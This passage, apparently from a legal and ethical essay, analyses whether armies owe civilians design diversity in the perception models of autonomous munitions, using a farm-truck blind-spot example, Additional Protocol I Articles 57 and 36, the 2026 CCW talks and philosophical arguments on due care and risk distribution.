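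How often this works depends on the shared fraction. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of having the blind spot, and one turns out to have it. If the models are independent, there is an 81% chance that the other two are free of it. If the shared fraction is 50%, that chance falls to 45%, and there is a 50% chance that both of the others have the blind spot too. A careful commander would therefore stop using all 90 munitions until testers had checked the remaining models.

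That check can be quick, because the testers now know what to look for. If a model correctly labels pictures of 29 different pipe trucks, the testers can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than 1 in 10 pipe trucks. With 299 different trucks and no errors, they can be equally confident that it mislabels fewer than 1 in 100.

Before any of this can happen, somebody has to notice the error and trace it to a model. The directive requires monitoring of weapons in service, but KJZZ reports that officials on three of the ten AI projects auditors examined did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. Some of those projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The records the Senate draft would require could help investigators identify the model. If they can't tell which model was in the munition that hit the truck, the commander has to ground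 all 90 or keep flying the faulty model.

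## Article 57 and the duty to take feasible precautions

US policy lets an army choose between one targeting model and several. The law of armed conflict may be more restrictive, because it requires attackers to take steps to spare civilians. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. No court appears to have considered whether the article can require design diversity, so the answer has to come from its wording, the declarations states made when they joined the treaty, and an older dispute about guided bombs.

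### What the article requires

Article 57 sets a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. It places more specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. When they choose weapons and tactics, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect the incidental harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

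The duty to verify targets fits the case of the farm truck with pipes in its rack better than the rule on choosing weapons does, so it is a better basis for a duty to diversify. The rule on choosing weapons concerns "incidental" harm, which usually means the harm that an attack on a lawful target does to people and objects nearby. Harm to the truck's driver is not incidental in this sense, because the munition aimed at him. A pilot can verify a target by looking at it, but a commander who launches an autonomous munition never sees the truck, so he relies on what he knows about the area and on the munition's perception model. The quality of the model therefore affects whether he has done everything feasible to verify the target.

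### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, Türkiye, India, Pakistan and Iran have not. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty, imposes many of the same duties. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed constant care, verification and the careful choice of weapons among the customary rules. The US has disputed parts of that study, but its military manual requires feasible precautions in planning and carrying out attacks.

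The disagreement is mostly about how far the duties extend. It surfaced in Geneva in 2026, at talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that it accepted the wording under discussion only as a technical reference. In its view, the obligations in the text, including legal reviews of weapons, apply to each state only as far as its existing duties go and are not settled customary law.

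### The meaning of "feasible"

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other states made almost identical declarations. The CCW's protocols on incendiary weapons and mines, both of which the US has joined, contain the same definition. The mines protocol also lists relevant circumstances, including whether alternatives are available.

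Under this definition, a commander may reject a precaution if waiting to carry it out would let a rocket launcher fire on his troops. The definition refers to the circumstances at the time of the attack, which may be years after the army bought the weapon. It does not mention money, but cost indirectly affects which precautions are feasible by determining what the army has in stock.

### Diversity as a precaution

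The case for a legal duty to use varied models or sensors has five steps:

1. A person who launches an autonomous munition decides upon an attack, and so must do everything feasible to verify the target.
2. In the last minutes before impact, only the munition's perception model can verify it.
3. A second model or sensor that errs on different objects makes this verification more reliable.
4. If the army has such a munition and can use it at little military cost, using it is feasible.
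5. A commander who launches the one-model munition instead has not done everything feasible.

Ukraine made a related argument at the Geneva talks. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate described mitigating bias in AI systems as part of the precautions that the law requires in attack and defence. He said the text should use "must" instead of "should", because precautions are "a duty, not an option". Engineers mitigate bias long before any attack, for instance by adding pipe trucks to a dataset that lacks them. If that counts as a precaution, adding a model trained on different data plausibly counts too. However, this was one delegation's view, and Ukraine was not talking about diversity among models.

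The third step is the weakest, and it holds for only one of the two remedies. In the example of the 90 munitions, a vote inside each weapon lowers the expected number of wrongful engagements, but a mixed fleet does not. Under Article 57, three mistakes that kill 30 people each are no better than one that kills 90, though they might differ morally. A lawyer can therefore argue that the article requires voting, but can hardly argue that a mixed fleet minimises harm.

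For sensors, the evidence for the third step is still thin because the test with camouflaged model vehicles included no civilian vehicles that resembled the targets. A commander would have trouble showing that a second sensor protects farmers, and anyone who accused the commander of omitting one would have trouble showing it too.

Other precautions may also work better. Suppose the commander launches 10 of the 90 munitions, checks what they hit, and launches the rest only if they made no mistake. With a uniform fleet and a 10% chance of the blind spot, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 10% × 10, or 1. That is fewer than the 2.5 expected with a vote among three independent models if all 90 fly at once, and the army needs only one model. This approach requires targets that can wait and a drone or satellite that can show what the first munitions hit. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*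 (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that meets in Geneva, would similarly have states limit how many engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously, as well as its types of target, area and time in operation. Where such limits are practicable, a commander can meet his duty without a second model.

### Only the weapons at hand

The specific duties in Article 57 fall on those who plan or decide upon an attack, which normally means commanders and their staff. Switzerland once declared that these duties applied only to commanders at battalion level and above, a reservation it later withdrew. Even the broadest common reading does not cover an official who signs a purchase contract in peacetime.

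A commander whose depot holds 90 identical munitions has no second targeting model to use. He can verify the target in another way, use a different weapon or not attack. He also cannot use a model that is still awaiting trials, so the burden of testing several versions limits what is feasible.

Critics can object that an army could then escape any precaution by never buying the equipment for it. The duty of constant care does not prevent this, because it applies only "in the conduct of military operations". Article 80 of the Protocol comes closer, because it requires states to take all necessary measures to carry out their obligations, which include verification. If an army's only munition cannot distinguish launchers from farm trucks well enough where the army expects to fight, the state arguably has to improve the munition or keep it out of that region. But a single good model might meet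 this minimum standard.

Software also makes the line between buying a weapon and attacking with it less clear. An army cannot produce a guided bomb an hour before an attack, but it may be able to load a different model onto a munition. If a munition can run any of three approved models, the commander chooses the model, and Article 57 covers that choice directly. If the commander knows that model A is unreliable in snow and model B is reliable, the commander would have to use B in snow.

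### The precision-guided munitions precedent

Lawyers have argued since the 1991 Gulf War about a similar question, whether a state that owns precision-guided weapons must use them. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in that war were precision-guided, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Guided weapons land much closer to the aim point, so they usually do less damage to the surroundings. Some lawyers concluded that a state must use them if it has them, at least in cities. Stuart Belt argued in 2000, after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, that customary law already required this.

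One objection was that a commander who uses up his guided bombs on easy targets may have none left for a bridge next to a hospital. Another was that a strict rule would demand more of rich states than of poor ones for the same attack. States have not accepted a general obligation to use precision-guided weapons. A group of experts wrote the 2009 manual on air and missile warfare under a Harvard programme. Under its Rule 8, there is no specific duty to use such weapons, but in some situations an attacker cannot meet the duty to minimise civilian harm without them.

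By analogy with guided weapons, no state has to buy several targeting models, but a commander who has them may have to use them in a particular attack. As guided weapons became common, it became harder to claim that using them was impracticable, and the same could happen with diverse models.

The analogy with guided bombs fails in two ways. A guided bomb can be used only once, but an army can copy an approved model to every munition it owns. The argument about saving stocks therefore has little force for software, though it still applies to infrared sensors and radars. On the other hand, testers can measure how far from the aim point a guided bomb lands, so a planner can compare it with an unguided one before an attack. The benefit of a second model depends on the shared fraction, which nobody has published for targeting models. If a commander's own army has not measured that benefit, it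 is hard to hold him to using a second model.

Precision also does not protect a person whom the attacker has mistaken for a target. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed a convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo that the crews took for a military one. Many of the vehicles were tractors carrying refugees, and about 70 to 75 civilians died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the attack in 2000. It wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets, but have some discretion over which means to use. It found that neither the crews nor their commanders had been reckless enough to justify criminal charges.

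That finding concerned crimes, and a state can breach Article 57 without anyone committing a crime. Still, the committee considered only the means the forces had. Its approach supports a duty to use a second sensor that is already on board or overhead, but not a duty to acquire one.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in an event note published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out these legal reviews, set requirements for human-machine interaction and run assurance processes. This makes Article 36 the more promising route to diversity, because a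 reviewer can examine the model, its training data and the test results before the army has bought 90 copies.

Under Article 36, the reviewer decides only whether the law prohibits the weapon, and a lawful weapon remains lawful even if a safer design exists. A reviewer who learned that a munition misidentifies pipe trucks could approve it for use at sea but not in farming districts. He could also conclude that it will never be reliable enough for its intended use with one model. The contractor could then add a second model, but could also retrain the first or add an operator.

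Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some parties to the Protocol have no procedure for such reviews, while some states outside it have effective procedures. He called review an emerging standard of international law. The US reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Later changes to a weapon pose a further difficulty, which the Geneva experts discussed at length. Under their December 2025 draft, states would review modifications with a "significant" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The UK preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons are used to that word, and the chair later adopted it throughout. Replacing one model with three would meet either standard. An update that improves average accuracy but makes two models more alike might not be reviewed, because no single weapon would seem to have changed much.

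A blind spot may also arise after the review. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, which concerns software that recommends targets to people, Viveros Álvarez (2024) gives the example of a system that treats all ambulances as legitimate targets after fighters misuse one. She doubts that an Article 36 review is enough for systems that armies test in the field. Several models would not help in her example if engineers retrained all of them on the same incident. The experts' draft addresses a related risk by barring a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.

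### What knowledge of a blind spot changes

Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong target, and the law does not treat every honest mistake as a violation. Many states declared when they joined the Protocol that any judgement of a commander must take into account the information reasonably available to him at the time. Legal responsibility in the pipe truck case would therefore depend heavily on who knew about the flaw. The table gives a judgement on each case, assuming a uniform fleet.

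| Who knows that the model mislabels pipe trucks? | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Nobody, despite thorough tests on local vehicles | An honest mistake |
| Nobody, because nobody tested farm vehicles | The state may have failed in its review; the commander may have failed to verify if he knew of the gap |
| Engineers, who did not warn the commander | The state may be responsible, the commander probably not |
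| The commander, who attacks where there are no farms | Lawful if he takes the other feasible precautions |
| The commander, who attacks in a farming district without further checks | Probably a breach of the duty to verify, and possibly a crime |

The last case need not be a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and a commander who hopes that no pipe truck appears does not intend to hit one. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for some unlawful attacks, which would make a conviction easier.

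A known blind spot does not make the weapon unlawful everywhere. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a munition that fails on one kind of truck is not one of these. The experts' draft would also prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander who knows about the pipe trucks can anticipate the effect and limit it by staying away from farms. He cannot anticipate undiscovered blind spots, and some of them will remain after any practical amount of testing.

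The legal case for a mixed fleet is stronger here than it was on average harm. After investigators trace a wrongful strike to a model, a commander with a uniform fleet must avoid farmland, have someone check each target, or stop using the weapon. Each option has a military disadvantage, which he is entitled to weigh. A commander with two other models can withdraw the faulty one and continue the attack, so he has little excuse for keeping it in use. But the other models may share the fault, so the duty to verify would require him to have them tested on pipe trucks first, or to use them elsewhere in the meantime.

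An army that compares several models in its laboratory will find more blind spots than one that tests a single model, and its commanders must take each one into account. This gives armies an incentive to test less. The duty to review new weapons and the phrase "reasonably available" weaken this incentive but don't remove it, because it is difficult to prove that an army should have thought to photograph irrigation pipes for its tests.

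### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

The group of government experts adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

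Nothing in the drafting history suggests that the agreed elements mention diversity or redundancy. The December 2025 draft asked states to test weapons, including in realistic simulations, to train operators, and to reduce bias in datasets and people's tendency to defer to machines. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft as requiring tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions. Neither draft includes a rule on using several models or on errors that many weapons share. When the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting for the review conference, he described a broad range of risk mitigation measures across a weapon's life cycle but did not mention diversity, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference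 of the High Contracting Parties*.

The July draft's requirement that the operation of autonomous weapons be traceable could still help a buyer find out whether two models are really different. The UK's delegate explained that, as a technical term, traceability means the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic of its decisions. Such records could reveal that two contractors had started from the same images. However, the UK thought it would be clearer to refer only to explainability, and Türkiye stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training datasets. Türkiye's position would not stop an army from demanding code and datasets from its own suppliers, but it makes allies less likely to compare their models.

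The chair removed the paragraph of the draft that came closest to dealing with procurement. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. A buyer could have complied with the paragraph by choosing a single adequate model, but it would at least have applied to the purchase itself.

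The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time and then return to civilian use. The restriction would keep ordinary pickups off the target list, which no combination of sensors can do. It would not protect the farm truck, because the munition mistakes it for a rocket launcher, which is military by nature.

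In November 2026, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that in 2028 the experts are also to give advice on the instrument's legal status, with a binding protocol among the options. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as conference president Julien Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

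Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) had predicted in August that opponents of a treaty might accept a renewed mandate that stopped short of negotiations. It added that even if they agreed to negotiate a protocol, they could still block it later. The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged states to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

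The existing duties to verify targets, take feasible precautions and review new weapons will govern autonomous weapons until at least 2028. A state can propose a rule on shared errors during the next two years, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block the proposal.

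## Whether diversity is owed to civilians or is only a cost

The specific legal duties to spare civilians fall on commanders, who can use only the weapons they have. A moral duty could also bind the officials who decide, years earlier, which weapons the army will have. The arguments for such a duty rest on care for civilians, the danger of mass error, and fairness. They do not all support the same remedy, and some count against a mixed fleet.

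### Due care and who pays for it

Philosophers of war have mostly treated due care as a question of how much danger soldiers must accept. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, a soldier who attacks a military target is not to blame for civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend, provided they are not disproportionate to the target's military value. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must also intend to spare civilians, and must take precautions even when these put the soldiers themselves in more danger. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) retells Walzer's example of Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although armed Germans would have heard it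 too.

In 2009 Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit debated the point in The New York Review of Books with Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence. Kasher and Yadlin agreed that an army must accept costs to spare civilians, but denied that those costs must include danger to its soldiers when it does not control the territory. Their examples of such costs included leaflets and more than 150,000 warning phone calls during an Israeli operation in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people stay behind after every warning, so an army has to find out who is still there, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

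Much of this disagreement disappears when the attacker is a munition. A second targeting model adds expense, weight and testing time, and Kasher and Yadlin accept burdens of that kind. Both sides could therefore support a duty to put several models in each weapon if doing so protected civilians. In the example of the 90 munitions and the farm trucks, a two-of-three vote lowers each driver's risk from 10% to 2.8% if the models are independent. A mixed fleet leaves every driver's risk at 10%, so due care is not a reason for an army to pay for one.

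Danger to soldiers returns if a more cautious weapon lets rocket launchers escape. Luban compares such choices with a risk transfer ratio:

risk transfer ratio = extra risk to civilians / risk that soldiers avoid

Luban argues that soldiers may not impose a large risk on civilians to avoid a smaller one themselves, because that treats a soldier's life as worth more. Suppose an army uses the three classifiers with a shared fraction of 30% in a district with 20 civilian vehicles for every launcher. If it requires a majority vote instead of unanimity, it attacks about 0.012 more civilian vehicles per launcher and misses 0.18 fewer launchers. If each attack on a civilian vehicle kills one person and each surviving launcher kills one soldier, the majority vote kills about 0.06 civilians for each soldier it saves, and Luban's argument does not rule it out. If only one surviving launcher in 20 kills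 a soldier, the majority vote kills about 1.3 civilians for each soldier it saves, and the army should require unanimity.

Kasher and Yadlin would give the soldiers' safety more weight than this. McMahan, in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, argues that such a priority could at most apply to soldiers fighting a just war. Luban rejects it entirely because soldiers are responsible for the violence they cause, whatever the nationality of the people it threatens. He allows an army to take extra care of its own citizens but holds that the minimum is the same for everyone. If that minimum includes using a second model near the army's own towns, the army must also use one abroad.

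### The same deaths, clustered or scattered

Suppose each of the 90 trucks has one driver. Both fleets then kill an average of 9 people, but mixing three independent models cuts the chance of killing all 90 from 10% to 0.1% and raises the chance of killing anybody from 10% to 27.1%. The case for a mixed fleet therefore has to rest on the view that deaths are worse when they happen together.

One reason to think so is that a large disaster can have consequences beyond the immediate deaths. Suppose that killing 90 civilians has a 5% chance of starting a wider war in which 10,000 people die, and that smaller incidents never do. The risk of war then adds 50 expected deaths for the uniform fleet and 0.5 for the mixed fleet. Every life counts equally in this argument, so it should persuade even people who see nothing special about clusters of deaths. But it depends on the assumption that smaller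 incidents never start the war. If any wrongful strike were equally likely to start it, the mixed fleet would be 2.7 times as likely as the uniform fleet to do so.

A community that loses many people at once also loses those who would have supported the survivors. This is a reason to mix the fleet only if the victims live near one another. The 90 trucks could be spread across a country, in which case a shared error in a uniform fleet would kill people in many separate places. A mixed fleet could still devastate one village if all the munitions sent there happened to carry the faulty model.

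On the other hand, each driver loses the same thing whether he dies alone or with 89 others. Scattered deaths may also attract less attention, so a fault that kills 30 people in separate incidents could go uncorrected for longer than one that kills 90 at once.

Concern about clusters can conflict with another common idea of fairness, that people should bear equal risks. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved this for risks that are independent of one another. The case of two people shows why. If their chances of dying are p1 and p2, one death has badness D1 and two deaths have badness D2, then:

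expected badness = (p1 + p2) × D1 + p1 × p2 × (D2 − 2 × D1)

For a fixed total risk, the chance that two people both die, p1 × p2, is largest when their risks are equal. Both may die if each has a 10% risk, but not if one has a 20% risk and the other has none. Somebody who prefers equal risks despite this must think that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, whereas somebody who fears catastrophes thinks they are more than twice as bad.

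Every driver faces a 10% risk in both fleets, so equality of risk gives no reason to prefer either. The fleets differ in how strongly the drivers' outcomes are correlated. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends Keeney's analysis to linked risks and derives conditions under which more equality and more correlation both make a situation more catastrophic.

Surveys partly support the fear of clustered deaths. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk for every member. If 90 people each face a 1 in 90 risk, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two do. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe, which favours the certain single death. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, found that people also care about equality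 of both risks and outcomes. Equality of outcome favours the uniform fleet, in which the drivers all live or all die.

The preferences in these surveys are not enough to justify making somebody else bear a higher risk. The table shows how much extra risk a dislike of clusters of deaths could require. It scores the harm from n deaths as n to the power a, so a = 1 counts every death equally and a higher value makes large clusters disproportionately worse. The middle column gives the blind-spot chance per model at which a mixed fleet of three independent models becomes as bad as a uniform fleet with a 10% chance.

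| Value of a | Blind-spot chance at which the fleets are equally bad | Expected deaths in that mixed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 1.1 | 11.0% | 9.9 |
| 1.5 | 15.4% | 13.9 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 19.0 |

An official who set a at 1.5 would accept nearly five more expected deaths to make the worst case rarer. That would be hard to defend to the drivers, each of whom would face a 15.4% risk instead of 10%. But if the models are equally good, mixing them doesn't raise the drivers' average risk, and even a slight dislike of clusters is a reason to mix them if the expense is small.

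### A job applicant and a truck driver

Fairness arguments about algorithms mostly come from hiring and lending. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that one employer who rejects somebody for an arbitrary reason usually does not wrong that person, but that it is wrong when many employers use the same tool and all reject the same person. Competing tools may not help, because algorithms that learn from the same data tend to misjudge the same people. Creel and Hellman suggest collecting several models of nearly equal accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. The models would still make errors, but not always about the same applicants.

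Using different models helps a job applicant, who needs only one employer to say yes, but increases the risk to a driver, who survives only if none of the munitions he passes attacks him. Suppose three models each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a particular person. If three firms all use one model, an applicant has a 10% chance of being rejected by all of them. If each firm uses a different model, the chance is 0.1%. A driver who passes three munitions with the same model has a 10% chance of being killed. If each munition has a different model, his chance is 27.1%.

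Their premise about isolated errors doesn't carry over to targeting either. They make an exception for fields such as criminal justice, where the interests at stake create a duty of accuracy, and that exception surely covers killing too. A driver killed because a munition mistook the truck for a launcher has been wronged even if no other munition would have made the same mistake.

Fairness does support a mixed fleet in a narrower case. Suppose that model A mislabels pipe trucks, model B water tankers and model C timber trucks, and that 90 munitions each meet one vehicle, 30 of each type. A fleet that uses only model A kills all 30 pipe-truck drivers and nobody else. An evenly mixed fleet kills an average of 10 drivers of each type of vehicle. The total is the same, but the deaths don't all fall on one trade or region. That could matter if the people whose vehicles are missing from the training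 pictures are already poor or marginalized.

The advantage holds only if each vehicle encounters one munition. If every vehicle passes three munitions with randomly assigned models, the uniform fleet still kills 30 drivers, but the mixed fleet kills an average of 63, because each driver has a 70% chance of encountering the model that misreads his vehicle. Where munitions patrol a district for weeks, spreading the errors fairly would kill more people than using a single model.

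Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, make a different case against shared models, based on the overall quality of decisions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. They prove that under certain conditions each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used their recruiters. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the same list. An independent recruiter might have found a better candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low.

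This could matter for munitions that divide targets by each attacking the most launcher-like object left. But the theorem requires that when two rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A blind spot can violate this condition, because the faulty model ranks the farm truck first and a real launcher second. Suppose two munitions find two launchers and one farm truck, and each model has a 10% chance of ranking the truck first. The truck is attacked 10% of the time if the munitions share a model and 19% of the time if they use two independent models.

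Even in hiring, the harm from sharing a model is in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the welfare lost in one kind of job market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

### How much worse may the other models be?

The main objection to diversity is that an army may have to field a model it knows to be less accurate. Developers often start from the same public network and the same pictures because these work best, so a contractor who avoids them may build a worse model. Each civilian exposed to that model then faces a risk that the army could have avoided.

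Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, discuss a principle from the philosopher James Lenman that sharpens this objection. It requires anyone who imposes a risk to aim precautions at the safety of each person affected, and to be able to justify the risk to each of them. Lenman imagines 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second policy saves more lives, but Lenman's principle rules it out because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others.

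A mixed fleet with one weaker model is harder to justify than that policy, because it leaves a third of the drivers worse off and makes nobody safer. Only a dislike of clustered errors could outweigh that.

Voting can tolerate weaker models, because the other models correct some of their errors. Suppose the best model has a chance p of the blind spot, the other two have a chance r each, and all three are independent. A two-of-three vote then fails with probability:

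2 × p × r + r² − 2 × p × r²

The vote stops being better than the best model alone when this equals p, which happens at:

r = (√(p × (1 − p)) − p) / (1 − 2 × p)

For p = 10%, r is 25%, so the other two models can be two and a half times as likely as the best model to have the blind spot before the vote loses its advantage. The table also covers the case where the two weaker models share half of their errors, for instance because they started from the same pre-trained network. The best model alone would cause 9 wrongful engagements on average.

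| Blind-spot chance of each weaker model | Expected wrongful engagements, all independent | The same, if the two weaker models share half their errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| 25% | 9.0 | 14.8 |

With that much sharing, the break-even point falls to just under 16%, because two related models can outvote the good one. A buyer therefore needs to check the weaker models against each other as well as against the best one.

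The army can keep weaker models from causing wrongful attacks by requiring the best model's agreement before any attack. If the munition attacks only when the best model and at least one other report a launcher, adding two independent models that are each wrong 25% of the time reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks from 9 to 3.9. The munition also misses more real launchers under this rule, and a commander who dislikes the misses may later switch to a simple majority vote.

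All of this assumes that the army knows which model is best at avoiding the blind spot, which ordinary tests may not reveal.

### Other ways to spend the money

The case for a second and third model also depends on what else the same money could buy. The vote prevents 72% of the expected wrongful engagements if the models are independent, and 42% if the shared fraction is 50%. If a cheaper measure would prevent more, the vote is hard to defend as a duty.

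The army could put the whole budget into one model. Developers would have to lower its chance of having the blind spot from 10% to 2.8% to match the vote among independent models, or to 5.8% to match the vote with half the errors shared. Hatton's comparison of software versions favoured three ordinary programs over one good one, but partly because a buyer could not tell which program was good. More testing would weaken that reason. If testers found and fixed three quarters of blind spots before the weapon went into service, a single model would cause about 2.3 wrongful engagements on average. But they are unlikely to find that many unless somebody thinks to photograph unusual loads.

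Narrowing missions reduces wrongful engagements even if no one foresaw the problem with pipe trucks. If the army sends only 30 of its 90 munitions into farming districts, the expected number of wrongful engagements with a single model falls from 9 to 3, and the worst case falls from 90 to 30. A mixed fleet of equally good models lowers the worst case but not the expected number. The drawback of narrower missions is that some launchers survive by hiding among farms.

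Human checks could do as well if operators had enough time and a sufficiently independent view to catch three in four wrongful attacks. Creel and Hellman describe a human check as a second classifier that works by a different method. On that description, an operator is a form of design diversity, and probably one of the more independent forms, since people and vision models make only moderately similar errors.

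### Acceptable risk as a public standard

Simpson and Müller propose that public authorities decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be and that engineers work out how to reach that level. They call the required reliability a tolerance level and explain it using the example of a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to survive certain loads and weather, an inspector checks it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

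They set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The risk to civilians must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. If human crews would wrongly attack 12 of the 90 trucks, a uniform fleet that attacks 9 on average meets the first condition. It fails the second if voting is available and works, reducing the average to 2.5. Read literally, the second condition would make voting compulsory wherever it lowers the risk, whatever it costs. This is stricter than their treatment of the bridge, which takes money into account. The difference is partly justified, because people who cross a bridge accept the risk and benefit from the crossing, while the truck driver never agreed to the risk from munitions.

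On this view, an army that met the standard with one model would not be blameworthy if the munition still killed a driver. It might owe his family compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a medicine worth selling, but the family would have no valid complaint merely because the army had bought one model instead of three.

The drug comparison also shows a problem with a standard that limits only average risk. Regulators can learn a drug's rate of side effects from thousands of patients because the patients react largely independently. In a uniform fleet, 90 encounters with pipe trucks provide almost no information about the average risk, because the fleet errs either every time or never. Simpson and Müller's conditions concern how high each person's risk is and how that risk is distributed, so they do not distinguish a 10% risk shared by all 90 drivers from 90 independent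 10% risks.

Regulators could close the gap with a second limit, such as a 1% maximum chance of more than 60 wrongful engagements. The uniform fleet would fail with a 10% chance, and so would the two-of-three vote with 2.8%. The mixed fleet would pass with 0.1%. If the standard also capped the average at 3, the mixed fleet would fail that cap and the vote would pass. An army that had to meet both limits might have to fly fewer munitions at a time.

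### When a duty would follow

The table gives the conditions under which each view would turn diversity from an option into a duty.

| View | Duty to use voting inside the weapon | Duty to field a mixed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Due care has a price | If it lowers each civilian's risk and no cheaper precaution does as well | If it lowers each civilian's risk, for example because commanders withdraw a faulty model sooner |
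| Every death counts equally | If it saves more lives than other uses of the money | If one large disaster would cause many further deaths |
| Clustered deaths are worse | If the models share few blind spots | If the models are about equally accurate and mixing them costs little |
| Errors should not all fall on one group | If the models' blind spots affect different groups | If the blind spots affect different groups and each civilian meets few munitions |
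| Acceptable risk is a public standard | If the army cannot meet the standard more cheaply with one model | If the standard limits mass errors as well as the average |

Under most of these views, whether diversity is owed to civilians depends on how often the candidate models fail on the same objects. A duty to test the models side by side is easier to defend than a duty to deploy several, because testing exposes no civilians to a weaker model.
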